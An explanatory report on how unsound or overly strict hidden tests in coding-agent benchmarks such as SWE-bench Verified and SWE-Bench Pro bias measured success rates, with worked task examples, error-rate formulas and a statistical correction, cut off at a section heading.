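# How flawed tests distort the coding-agent evaluations used for dangerous-capability thresholds

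## How coding agents are graded and why the grades matter for safety

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to complete a software task. AI developers measure these agents' capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. In the most widely used coding benchmarks, an agent is counted as solving a task if its code passes automated tests, and no person reads its work. The agent's score is the percentage of tasks solved.

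Companies publish these scores when they release a model. Some also use them as evidence of whether a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards, so the quality of the tests matters a great deal. Tests can fail correct work by requiring something missing from the task description, or pass incorrect work by checking too little.

### One task from issue to verdict

SWE-bench, the model for many later coding benchmarks, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug in a project files an issue, a public report of the problem. Someone then proposes a fix in a pull request, which usually contains a change to the program and new tests for that change. The maintainers, who run the project, review the pull request and merge it if they are satisfied.

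*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) prints one such task in full, labelled astropy-14365. Astropy is a Python library for astronomers, and one of its functions reads tables in QDP, the text format of a plotting program. A user reported that the function crashed on a file beginning with the command `read serr 1 2`, because Astropy recognised only the upper-case form, `READ SERR 1 2`. The user pointed out that QDP itself ignores case and that people often type these files by hand.

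The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository (the project's whole codebase) as it stood just before the fix, but not the fix or the new tests. It returns a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and lines to add.

The human-written fix, known as the reference patch or gold patch, changed two lines. One change made Astropy ignore case when it works out what kind of line it is reading. The other did the same for `NO`, QDP's marker for a missing value, which Astropy had also recognised only in capitals. *Bug Report Specification Refinement with Trajectory Guidance for Automated Program Repair* (Al Fahim, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the issue never mentions this second problem.

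Grading happens in the harness, the software and computing environment that run the agent and check its solution. The procedure has four steps:

1. The harness restores the repository to its state before the fix and installs it.
2. It adds the hidden tests from the pull request.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit the code, the harness tries to repair its formatting and applies it again.
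4. It runs the tests and records a result for each one.

The grade depends on two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is applied, so passing them is supposed to show that the agent resolved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, also called regression tests, pass both before and after the patch and are meant to show that the agent broke nothing else. The Astropy task has one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests. The agent gets credit only if it passes all nine, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure.

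Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, replaced the upper-case command pattern with a lower-case one. Lower-case commands now worked but upper-case ones no longer did, so the patch failed the new test and some of the old ones. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents by reinforcement learning, shows two closer attempts by one model at different stages of its training. At the early stage, the model made only the command pattern ignore case, and its patch passed eight of nine tests but scored zero. At the later stage, the model also handled the missing-value marker and passed all nine.

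A single test separated those two attempts, which is normal for SWE-bench. According to Jimenez and colleagues, the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests. The regression tests can reveal damage to existing behaviour, but by construction they already passed while the bug was there, so usually only one test checks whether the agent fixed it.

### The main benchmarks

Four benchmarks account for most of the evidence on grading errors.

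- SWE-bench (2023) has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests and kept merged ones that resolved an issue, changed the test files and turned at least one test from failing to passing.
- SWE-bench Verified (2024) is a subset of 500 of those tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, with three developers labelling each task.
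- SWE-Bench Pro (2025), from the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, released 731 of them publicly, held back 858, and drew the remaining 276 from the private code of startups.
- Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks that people wrote by hand, in areas such as system administration, security and machine learning. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of each task: an instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and a worked solution. The version in use in November 2026 was 2.1, according to *You don't need long context* (2026).

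The first three are built from GitHub pull requests, although SWE-Bench Pro requires much larger changes (107 lines across four files on average) and its public tasks cover Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes. Terminal-Bench doesn't use pull requests, but a test script grades it too. Scores on all four depend partly on the software that connects the model to the computer, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and agent software.

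Scores on these benchmarks have risen quickly. The best result in the original SWE-bench paper was Claude 2's 1.96%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a top score of 80.9% on Verified by February 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro in eight months. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July after auditing the tasks. Once a model solves four tasks in five, flawed tasks can make up a large part of the rest, so it becomes hard to tell whether a failure is due to the model or the test.

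### The test oracle and the oracle problem

Software engineers worried about this long before language models could write code. Knowing whether a program's output is right can be much harder than running the program, and whatever supplies that knowledge is called a test oracle. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. In a 1981 passage that DevelopSense quotes, he described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output that could take many forms, including tables, hand-calculated values and informal descriptions of the design.

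Sometimes no usable oracle exists. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* called a program "non-testable" if it has no oracle or if the correct output is too difficult to work out in practice. Many scientific programs are like this because people write them to find answers they don't already know. One workaround she discussed was to have someone independently write a second program to the same specification and compare the outputs. The second program can also have mistakes, so agreement between the two is evidence of correctness but not proof.

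The standard survey of the field dates from 2015. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the oracle problem as the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour, given some input. They also give a precise way to describe how an oracle goes wrong. Let D be the oracle that a tester actually has, and let G be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. For any observed behaviour a:

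- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that whatever D accepts really is correct.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that D accepts everything that is correct.

An oracle is unsound if it passes some wrong behaviour and incomplete if it fails some correct behaviour. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that the ground truth cannot be known except in trivial cases.

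The problem is harder for coding benchmarks. The definitions above concern behaviour that someone has observed, whereas a benchmark grades a whole patch on a handful of observations. Even if every check in a test suite is right, a bad patch can pass because no test tries the input on which it fails.

### Why a maintainer's tests are a poor general standard

Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to grade coding agents. The tests confirm that the change does what its author intended, and they help stop later changes from undoing it. A maintainer who reviews the pull request can also read the code, ask its author questions and request changes, so the developers writing the tests don't need to consider other ways of solving the same problem. OpenAI explains that such tests can be too strict because they validate one specific change and do not set a standard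 that is independent of the implementation.

In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user noticed that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. After discussion in the pull request, the maintainers decided to retire the setting rather than make it work, which would have been an obvious fix. The hidden test therefore requires a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will be removed) with the maintainers' exact wording. The agent sees neither the discussion nor the test, and OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible to solve.

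It is also easy to find wrong patches that pass the tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new method works only if the password is a text string, so the reference patch converts it to text first. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that leave out the conversion and still pass, because the original test uses only a password that is already text. They describe developer-written tests as necessary but insufficient for correctness, meaning that a correct patch must pass them but a patch that passes may still be wrong. The second claim seems right, but the first is too generous to the tests, because a reasonable fix can fail them, as the scikit-learn task shows.

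SWE-Bench Pro tries to address overly strict tests. Deng and colleagues had people add a list of requirements to each task and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. Reviewers also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. These steps should reduce the number of correct patches that fail, but they do little about wrong patches that pass, and removing a test can only make a suite easier to satisfy. The steps also change what the benchmark measures. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the agent implements a change already specified in detail, and that the benchmark largely doesn't test its ability to resolve ambiguity.

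### Four possible verdicts

Any graded patch falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is correct and whether it passes.

| | The patch passes the tests | The patch fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The patch is correct | Correct acceptance: the later *Maco-RL* patch for Astropy | False rejection: a scikit-learn patch that makes `copy` work |
| The patch is wrong or incomplete | False acceptance: a Django patch that does not convert the password to text | Correct rejection: Claude 2's patch for Astropy |

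The false acceptance rate (α) is the share of wrong patches that pass the tests, and the false rejection rate (β) is the share of correct patches that fail them. Many papers call these errors false positives and false negatives. False acceptances raise a benchmark score and false rejections lower it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

A reader can tell which column a patch belongs in from the test results, but choosing the row takes judgment. The early *Maco-RL* patch, which passed eight of nine tests, shows why. The issue's title is about commands, and `NO` is not a command, so on a literal reading the patch did what the user asked and the ninth test rejected it unfairly. But the user also wrote that QDP is not case sensitive, and an engineer looking through the same file would have come across the comparison with `NO`. On that reading, the patch is incomplete and the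 rejection is correct. The second reading seems somewhat better, but two careful reviewers could disagree. Any estimate of α or β depends on many such judgments.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own safety framework requires specified safeguards or decisions, such as tighter security or a delayed release. Autonomous coding contributes to several of the abilities that worry developers. AI research consists largely of writing and running software, so a model that can complete long software projects alone could speed up the development of more powerful models. The same skills help a model find and exploit security flaws and operate on computers for long periods without human help. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it described autonomous software engineering as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy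 in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for tracking that level.

If tests reject too much correct work, a model can cross a threshold without its score showing it, and the company may release it without the safeguards its own policy requires. The company may also impose restrictions too early, or direct its safety research at the wrong problem, if tests accept too much wrong work. In 2024 OpenAI was mainly concerned about underestimation, and had reason to be. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, using the best open-source agent software available for each. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which may explain part of the increase, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

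## How grading errors shift a measured success rate

A model's ability determines whether false acceptances or false rejections affect its score more, so the same tests can make a weak model look better than it is and a strong model look worse.

Let p be the model's true success rate, meaning the share of tasks for which it writes a correct patch. Let q be the measured pass rate, the figure that a developer publishes. A share p of the patches is correct, and the tests pass all of these except the fraction β that they wrongly reject. The remaining share, 1 − p, is wrong, and the tests pass a fraction α of these by mistake. Adding the two gives

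q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

Subtracting p from both sides gives the bias, the gap between the published figure and the truth:

q − p = α − p(α + β)

A model that solves nothing scores α, and one that solves everything scores 1 − β. The bias falls linearly as p rises, reaching zero at p = α/(α + β), because a stronger model writes fewer wrong patches that the tests could accept and more correct ones that they could reject. Below that point, wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections on average and the score is too high, while above it the score is too low.

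Suppose α = 0.10 and β = 0.20, which are round numbers for illustration (later sections cover measured rates). The crossover is at 0.10/0.30, or one third. On a benchmark of 300 tasks, three models would score as follows.

| True success rate | Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 of 60 | 24 of 240 | 72 of 300, or 24% |
| 33.3% | 80 of 100 | 20 of 200 | 100 of 300, or 33.3% |
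| 80% | 192 of 240 | 6 of 60 | 198 of 300, or 66% |

The crossover can also be much higher. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to benchmarks graded by a language model. In its main example, the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This puts the crossover at 75%, so the grader overstates the success rate of every model whose true rate is below that.

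Grading errors also make models look more alike. The true gap between the weakest and strongest models in the table is 60 points, but the measured gap is 42. If α and β are the same for two models, the difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by 1 − α − β, which is 0.70 here. Statisticians call this factor Youden's index, or J. As long as J is positive, the better model still gets the higher expected score, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from random variation.

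The measured gaps between leading coding agents are small. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that the best 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified were within 8.8 points of one another. They compared each submission with its neighbour in the ranking, using a statistical test based only on tasks where the two had different results. None of the 29 pairs differed by more than chance could explain. If J were 0.70 for all of these agents, the true spread would be about 12.6 points.

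### The correction and its origin in epidemiology

Solving the first formula for p gives a way to undo the bias:

p = (q − α)/(1 − α − β)

With the illustrative error rates, a measured 66% becomes (0.66 − 0.10)/0.70, or 80%.

The correction comes from medicine. A screening test misses some people who have a disease and flags some who don't, so the share of people who test positive differs from the share who are ill. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the first share is a bad estimate of the second and gave a formula to correct it. In coding benchmarks, a correct patch corresponds to a patient with the disease, and a pass corresponds to a positive result. Medical papers usually write the formula in terms of sensitivity (1 − β) and specificity (1 − α).

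*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study that compared a rapid test with a more reliable one, the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 people without HIV. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated HIV prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, because when a disease is rare, even a small false-positive rate produces a large share of the positive results.

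But the corrected figure has a standard error, a measure of its likely random error, of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the figure. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. The data are compatible with both almost no HIV in this group and the original 5.3%.

Correcting a benchmark score for grading errors also increases its random error. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 80% and a measured rate of 66% on 500 tasks, which are a random sample of the work the benchmark is meant to represent. With perfect tests, the standard error would be 1.8 points. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.20, both known exactly, the standard error of the corrected score is 3.0 points, because the correction divides by 1 − α − β = 0.70, which magnifies random error. Matching the precision of perfect tests would take nearly three times as many tasks.

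Reviewers have to estimate α and β by reading patches. If they check 100 correct patches and 100 wrong ones, the variance formula in Lee and colleagues gives a standard error of about 5.5 points. Almost all of the increase comes from uncertainty about β, since most of a strong model's patches are correct. Reviewers therefore need to read failed patches as well as passed ones, because reading only passed patches can expose false acceptances but can't show how many correct patches the tests rejected.

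The formula cannot correct a score if α + β = 1. The tests then pass correct and wrong patches equally often, so the denominator is zero and the score contains no information about the model. The formula can also return an impossible value, such as a negative success rate when q is below the assumed α. Edwards and colleagues point out that such a value means the assumed error rates are wrong for these data or, in a small sample, that the value is due to chance.

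*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a case from a different kind of grading, in which a language model checked the work of deployed transaction agents. The model flagged no defects in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23. When a grader flags no defects, the correction gives zero or less at any sensitivity, so only independent human checks could have revealed the problem.

### Error rates borrowed from another model

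Reviewing patches by hand to estimate α and β is expensive. Lee and colleagues show that one set of estimates can be applied to every model, as long as the grader's behaviour depends only on whether an answer is correct. The correction then works even if the model used for calibration is much better or worse than the model being measured.

For coding tests, this would mean that every correct patch is equally likely to fail, whichever model wrote it. That seems unlikely, because a test that demands a particular function name will reject fewer correct patches from a model that tends to choose the same names as the project's maintainers.

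Suppose a model's true success rate is 80% and the tests reject only 10% of its correct patches, while α is still 0.10. Its measured score is 74%. An evaluator who borrows β = 0.20 from an earlier model will "correct" this to 91%, which is further from the truth than the raw score was. In general, if model A has error rates α_A and β_A and the evaluator uses those of model B, the corrected score is off by

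[(1 − p)(α_A − α_B) − p(β_A − β_B)]/(1 − α_B − β_B)

where p is A's true success rate. For a strong model, an error in β does most of the damage because β is multiplied by p. The denominator then magnifies the error.

Fiedler (2026) investigated this problem with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. Mistral Large then read their reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the right choice. Fiedler could check every verdict against the answer key.

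Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. Mistral's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates put it 33 points behind, because Mistral rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Using each model's own error rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate. The interval was this wide because the correction divides by J, which was only about 0.09 for Gemma.

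A language model judging biology answers is a much worse grader than a typical test suite, so we shouldn't expect a reversal of the same size on SWE-bench. Still, some evidence suggests that error rates also differ between coding agents. If α and β were the same for every agent, better tests would spread the scores out without changing their expected order. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and repaired the program that reads the test results. These changes moved 18 of 44 entries in the rankings for SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the benchmark, and 11 of 45 for SWE-bench Verified. The later *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 Verified tasks, and the rank correlation between the old and new leaderboards was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order.

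This evidence is weaker than it looks because the entries' scores are so close. Liu and colleagues found a median gap of one task between adjacent entries in the top 30, so a few changed grades, spread randomly across entries, can reorder much of the table.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied HumanEval and MBPP, two older benchmarks made up of short programming exercises. They ran solutions that had passed the original tests against much larger test suites, and the solutions from weaker models failed more often.

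Stroebl and colleagues establish that a pass from a weak model is less trustworthy than a pass from a strong one, but not that α is higher for weaker models. In the table above, α is 10% throughout, yet 24 of the weakest model's 72 passes are wrong, compared with 6 of the strongest model's 198, because the weakest model writes more wrong code.

### Flaws that stay with the task

Test flaws belong to particular tasks, so α and β vary from task to task, although we have so far treated them as constant across the benchmark. For example, one task's hidden test requires a function name that the issue never mentions, while the next task's test is fair.

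The formula for q holds if α and β are the rates for the model being tested, but those rates change as models improve. In a set of 100 tasks, for example, 60 might be easy and have sound tests, while the other 40 are hard and have tests that reject half of all correct patches. A weak model that solves 30 easy tasks and no hard ones has a β of zero. A stronger model that solves all the easy tasks and 20 hard ones has about 10 of its 80 correct patches rejected, so its β is about 12.5%. A model that solves everything has a β of 20%. The rate rises because stronger models solve more of the tasks with bad tests, so an evaluator who measured β only on the weak model would find no problem.

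Results on SWE-bench Verified fit flaws of this kind much better than they fit random errors. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten submissions all passed the same 285 of the 500 tasks, or 57%. If the tests independently rejected each correct patch with probability β = 20%, ten correct patches for the same task would all pass only about 11% of the time (0.8^10), so the ten agents would share only about 54 successes even if they had solved every task. Independent false rejections could produce 285 shared successes only if β were below about 5.5%. A higher β is possible only if the errors fall mostly on the same tasks for every agent.

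When developers average scores over several runs of a benchmark, they remove the luck of individual runs, such as a model overlooking a file once, but not the error from a test that rejects the same correct solution every time. The average therefore settles on q, not p, and a narrow range between runs can give a false impression of accuracy.

### Ceilings from impossible tasks

In the extreme case, the tests reject every solution that anyone could reasonably write from the task description. If a share c of tasks is like this, no model can score above 1 − c without cheating. As the best models approach that ceiling, their scores stop rising even if their abilities keep improving.

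OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and judged 59.4% of them so flawed that they were extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, the ceiling would be 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%. The true ceiling could be lower, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

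But models can exceed this ceiling. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen some of the solutions in training, a problem that a later section covers.

A model's score on SWE-Bench Pro can exceed the share of tasks that are sound. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken, yet the best model passed 80.3%. That model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, and more if it failed any of the sound ones.

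Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tasks with low-coverage tests, which are easier to pass than they should be. OpenAI's automated review found this to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and its human reviewers found it in 9.4%. If these tasks are not counted as broken, the apparent ceiling rises to between 75% and 77%, which is still below the best score of 80.3%. So models can pass some tasks with overly strict tests or missing requirements, by guessing luckily, reading the surrounding code carefully or recalling the solution from memory. The best score also limits β. Unless the tests are worse than chance, a pass rate cannot exceed 1 − β, so the tests rejected at most about 20% of that model's correct patches.

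Tasks that every model fails may be hard rather than impossible. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified all failed the same 51 of its 500 tasks. Liu and colleagues compared these tasks with difficulty estimates that software developers had made before any of the agents existed. The developers had expected 33% of the 51 tasks to take more than an hour and 14% to take less than 15 minutes. Of the 285 tasks that all ten agents solved, they had expected 49% to take less than 15 minutes.

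Many of the unsolved tasks are therefore probably just hard. But the estimates can't rule out that some are also unfair, because a large change gives its author more opportunities to write tests for details that the issue leaves out.

### Counting the best of several attempts

Some developers let a model try each task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt passes. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard estimate. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, then

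pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. If 15 of 200 attempts at a task pass, pass@1 is 7.5% and pass@10 is about 55%.

Extra attempts give a model more chances to find a correct solution, but also more chances to get a wrong one past the tests. Suppose a model can't solve a task, and the tests accept each of its wrong patches independently with probability α. The chance that at least one of k patches passes is 1 − (1 − α)^k. With α = 0.05, a model that can't solve any of the tasks would score about 5% on a single attempt and 40% on the best of ten.

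That calculation assumes every task is equally lenient. The result is very different if the same average α comes from a few bad tests.

| Where the false acceptances come from | Score on one attempt | Score on the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every task's tests accept 5% of wrong patches | 5% | 40% |
| One task in ten has tests that accept half of wrong patches | 5% | 10% |
| One task in twenty has tests that accept every wrong patch | 5% | 5% |

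If the attempts at each task are independent, an average α of 5% can produce at most 40%, and any variation in α between tasks lowers that figure. Models also tend to repeat their mistakes, which lowers it further. Real benchmarks probably fall somewhere between the first and last rows, since a low-coverage test typically accepts some wrong patches and rejects others. To tell where a benchmark falls, an evaluator needs to know how the errors are distributed across tasks as well as the average α.

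Repeated attempts have the opposite effect on false rejections. If β were 20% and errors were independent across attempts, ten correct patches would all fail only about once in ten million times, so pass@10 would almost eliminate the problem. Extra attempts don't help when the flaw is persistent. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of school mathematics problems. The model was marked wrong every time on only one problem, for which the answer key was incorrect.

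Some tests reject only some correct solutions. Brown and colleagues also ran known-correct solutions through the tests for 122 competitive programming problems, and for 35 of the problems at least one correct solution failed. Some of these problems allow several right outputs, but the tests accept only one. A model that keeps trying may eventually produce the accepted output, which Brown and colleagues compare to rolling dice. Pass@k then recovers some of the credit that the tests wrongly withheld, but it does so by rewarding repeated attempts.

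Passes on later attempts are also less reliable, as Stroebl and colleagues show with a simple model based on results for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. The language model writes a correct solution 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the language model stops once a solution passes. About 16% of the solutions that pass on the first attempt are wrong. Most easy tasks pass on that attempt, so the tasks that reach a second attempt are mainly hard ones. As a result, 42% of the solutions that pass on the second attempt are wrong, and 58% of those that pass on the third.

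Stroebl and colleagues found the same tendency in their experiments. The share of wrong solutions rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not find an intuitive reason for the difference.

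## Task descriptions that omit what the tests require

Maintainers can settle details in a pull request that are missing from the issue, as in the scikit-learn task. The developer who writes the tests knows everything the pull request changes, including the name of a new function or the wording of an error message, but the user who filed the issue may never have looked at the code. The agent has only the issue and the old code to work from.

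A correct patch can fail because of four kinds of mismatch:

- The tests import or call something by a name that the description never gives.
- The tests check behaviour that belongs to a different issue.
- The tests accept only one exact message, value or file path, although others would do.
- The description contradicts the tests.

OpenAI calls tests "overly strict" if they enforce unstated names or exact values. It calls a task underspecified if the description omits behaviour that the tests check and an agent could not reasonably infer, and a description misleading if it contradicts the tests.

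### A hidden function name: pylint-4551

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the optional notes in Python code that give the type of a variable. In the user's example, a class took an argument written as `a: str = None`. The hint `str` means that `a` should hold text, which can't be inferred from the default value, `None`. The user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

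The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation` as part of the solution. The new tests import it by name:

`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

Suppose an agent also makes pyreverse read type hints, but puts the code in a function called `read_type_hint`. The diagrams come out as the user wanted. When the harness loads the test file, however, Python can't find `get_annotation`, which the file imports, and stops with an import error. No test in the file runs, so none checks the diagrams. The harness counts the missing results as failures, and the agent scores zero.

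OpenAI reports that many valid solutions fail this way. A model might happen to create a function with the right name, but it would also have to put it in the right module, `pylint.pyreverse.utils`.

The hidden name can also belong to a smaller part of the code. In django-14725, the tests use a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly ask for. One OpenAI model knew about it from Django's release notes. A later section covers this kind of success.

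### Behaviour from other issues: sympy-18199

SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x that satisfy

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p.

A user noticed that `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which solves xⁿ ≡ a (mod p), missed a root. When p divides a, x = 0 is a solution, so the user's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, should return 0, but it doesn't. An agent can fix this in a few lines by checking whether p divides a.

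The pull request did much more. It closed three issues about `nthroot_mod`, and its author noted that the function now supported composite moduli (values of p that are not prime). These are harder to handle because an equation can have more solutions. A number has at most two square roots modulo a prime, but x² ≡ 1 (mod 15) has four solutions: 1, 4, 11 and 14. The usual method is to split the modulus into powers of primes, solve the equation for each power and combine the answers.

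The SWE-bench Verified description covers only the missing zero, while the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The description gives no hint of the extra work. It calls the modulus p, the usual letter for a prime, and the only modulus in the user's example is 17, which is prime.

The SymPy tests check behavior that users can see and had asked for, so adding the two missing issues to the description would make the task fair. To make pylint-4551 fair, the description would have to specify part of the design, or the tests would have to examine the diagrams instead of calling a helper function. A fuller account of what the user wanted would not help. In its audit of Verified, OpenAI found tests that enforce implementation details about twice as often as tests for extra functionality.

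The extra behaviour can also result from how a developer fixed the problem. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes django-13794, where a user reported that the `add` template filter failed to join ordinary text to a "lazy" string, which Django evaluates only when needed. The tests also require that two lazy integers can be added with a plus sign. An agent that repairs only the filter passes the filter's tests but fails the lazy-integer test, which requires a change to lazy objects in general.

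### Exact values and contradictory instructions

In django-16667, a form field for entering dates crashed if someone submitted an enormous year, month or day. The issue's only requirement is that the field stop crashing. The hidden test requires the field to return the exact text `0-0-0`, which appears nowhere in the issue. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the field already returns other invalid dates as the user submitted them. A developer who followed that convention would stop the crash but fail the test.

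SWE-Bench Pro has the same problem, even though its makers added a list of requirements to each task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revises the benchmark's public tasks and gives an example from vuls, a security scanner. The instructions told the agent to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two of the four agent setups tested did so and reported `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample` because the reference patch removes the ending, which the instructions didn't mention. The revision repaired the task by adding one sentence.

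Sometimes the description is wrong. In another SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent has to convert entries in a table of contents into Markdown, a simple text format. The description specifies the exact spacing, and its example has one space before the first vertical bar. OpenAI points out that the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail. Dan and colleagues found a task in webclients where a function takes an `Element` according to its description, but the test passes it a `Document`, a different type of object.

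An agent may happen to guess a requirement that the description omits, but to pass a test that contradicts the description, it has to disregard its instructions. A pass on the table-of-contents task would therefore be poor evidence of skill and might indicate that the model had seen the answer.

### How much hidden names cost

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how far hidden requirements affect one benchmark's results and compared that benchmark with four others. Individual cases can't show the size of this effect.

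Ding calls it a "specification-oracle gap" when passing the tests requires information missing from the task description, such as the name of a constant, the path of a module or an exact message. A benchmark with such gaps partly measures whether agents reproduce details of the original project's code.

To find the gaps, Ding built a static audit, a program that examines tests in five programming languages without running them. For every test that counts towards the score, it identifies and classifies each name, path and literal (a fixed value written directly into the code) that the test depends on. On examples held back for checking, the audit had a precision of 89.2% and a recall of 92.9%, which means that about one flag in nine was a false alarm and the audit missed about one gap in fourteen.

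Ding then applied the audit to *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent develops a codebase through a series of milestones. In the standard setting, the agent builds on its own earlier work, which can make gaps in the task descriptions worse. An agent that had to invent a name at one milestone will carry it into the next, where the tests may expect the original name. Ding's formal definition includes inconsistencies caused by such chains of tasks.

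In 25 of the 98 graded milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that the description did not state and the agent could not infer. Across 35 published runs, Ding found that build units (parts of a program compiled and tested together) with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, while comparable units without one failed in 48.4%.

Hidden names may not account for the whole 32-point difference. Although Ding chose comparable units, the affected ones may also contain harder work, because new names come with new functions and files.

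A second experiment avoids this problem. Ding took the reference solution and withheld a single hidden name from it. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled, so the missing name kept them from running at all, as with `get_annotation`. Task difficulty can't explain that result, since the rest of the solution was there.

Even so, units with hidden names passed in about a fifth of runs. Some of those names may have been wrongly flagged as hidden when an agent could infer them. In the other cases, the agents must have guessed the names or remembered them.

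The gaps in the task descriptions favoured agents that reproduce the original names. Removing the affected tests shifted scores within individual repositories but left the benchmark's ranking of agents largely unchanged. That is reassuring for someone who wants to know which agent is best, but less so for a developer who needs to know whether a model is capable enough to cross a threshold.

Across the four other benchmarks, the number of gaps seemed to depend on how people had built the tasks. A third or more of the tasks had gaps in benchmarks that used release notes or summaries written by a language model as descriptions. There were almost none in benchmarks whose makers had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests. Four benchmarks are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because people who write release notes are describing changes to users and usually have no reason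 to list internal names. Screening can still miss gaps. Three software developers reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified, and pylint-4551 still got through.

Ding also found that how much a gap in the task description lowers the agent's score depends on how the harness grades. If one missing name prevents a whole group of tests from running, the agent loses credit for work unrelated to that name.

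### Inferring a convention or guessing a choice

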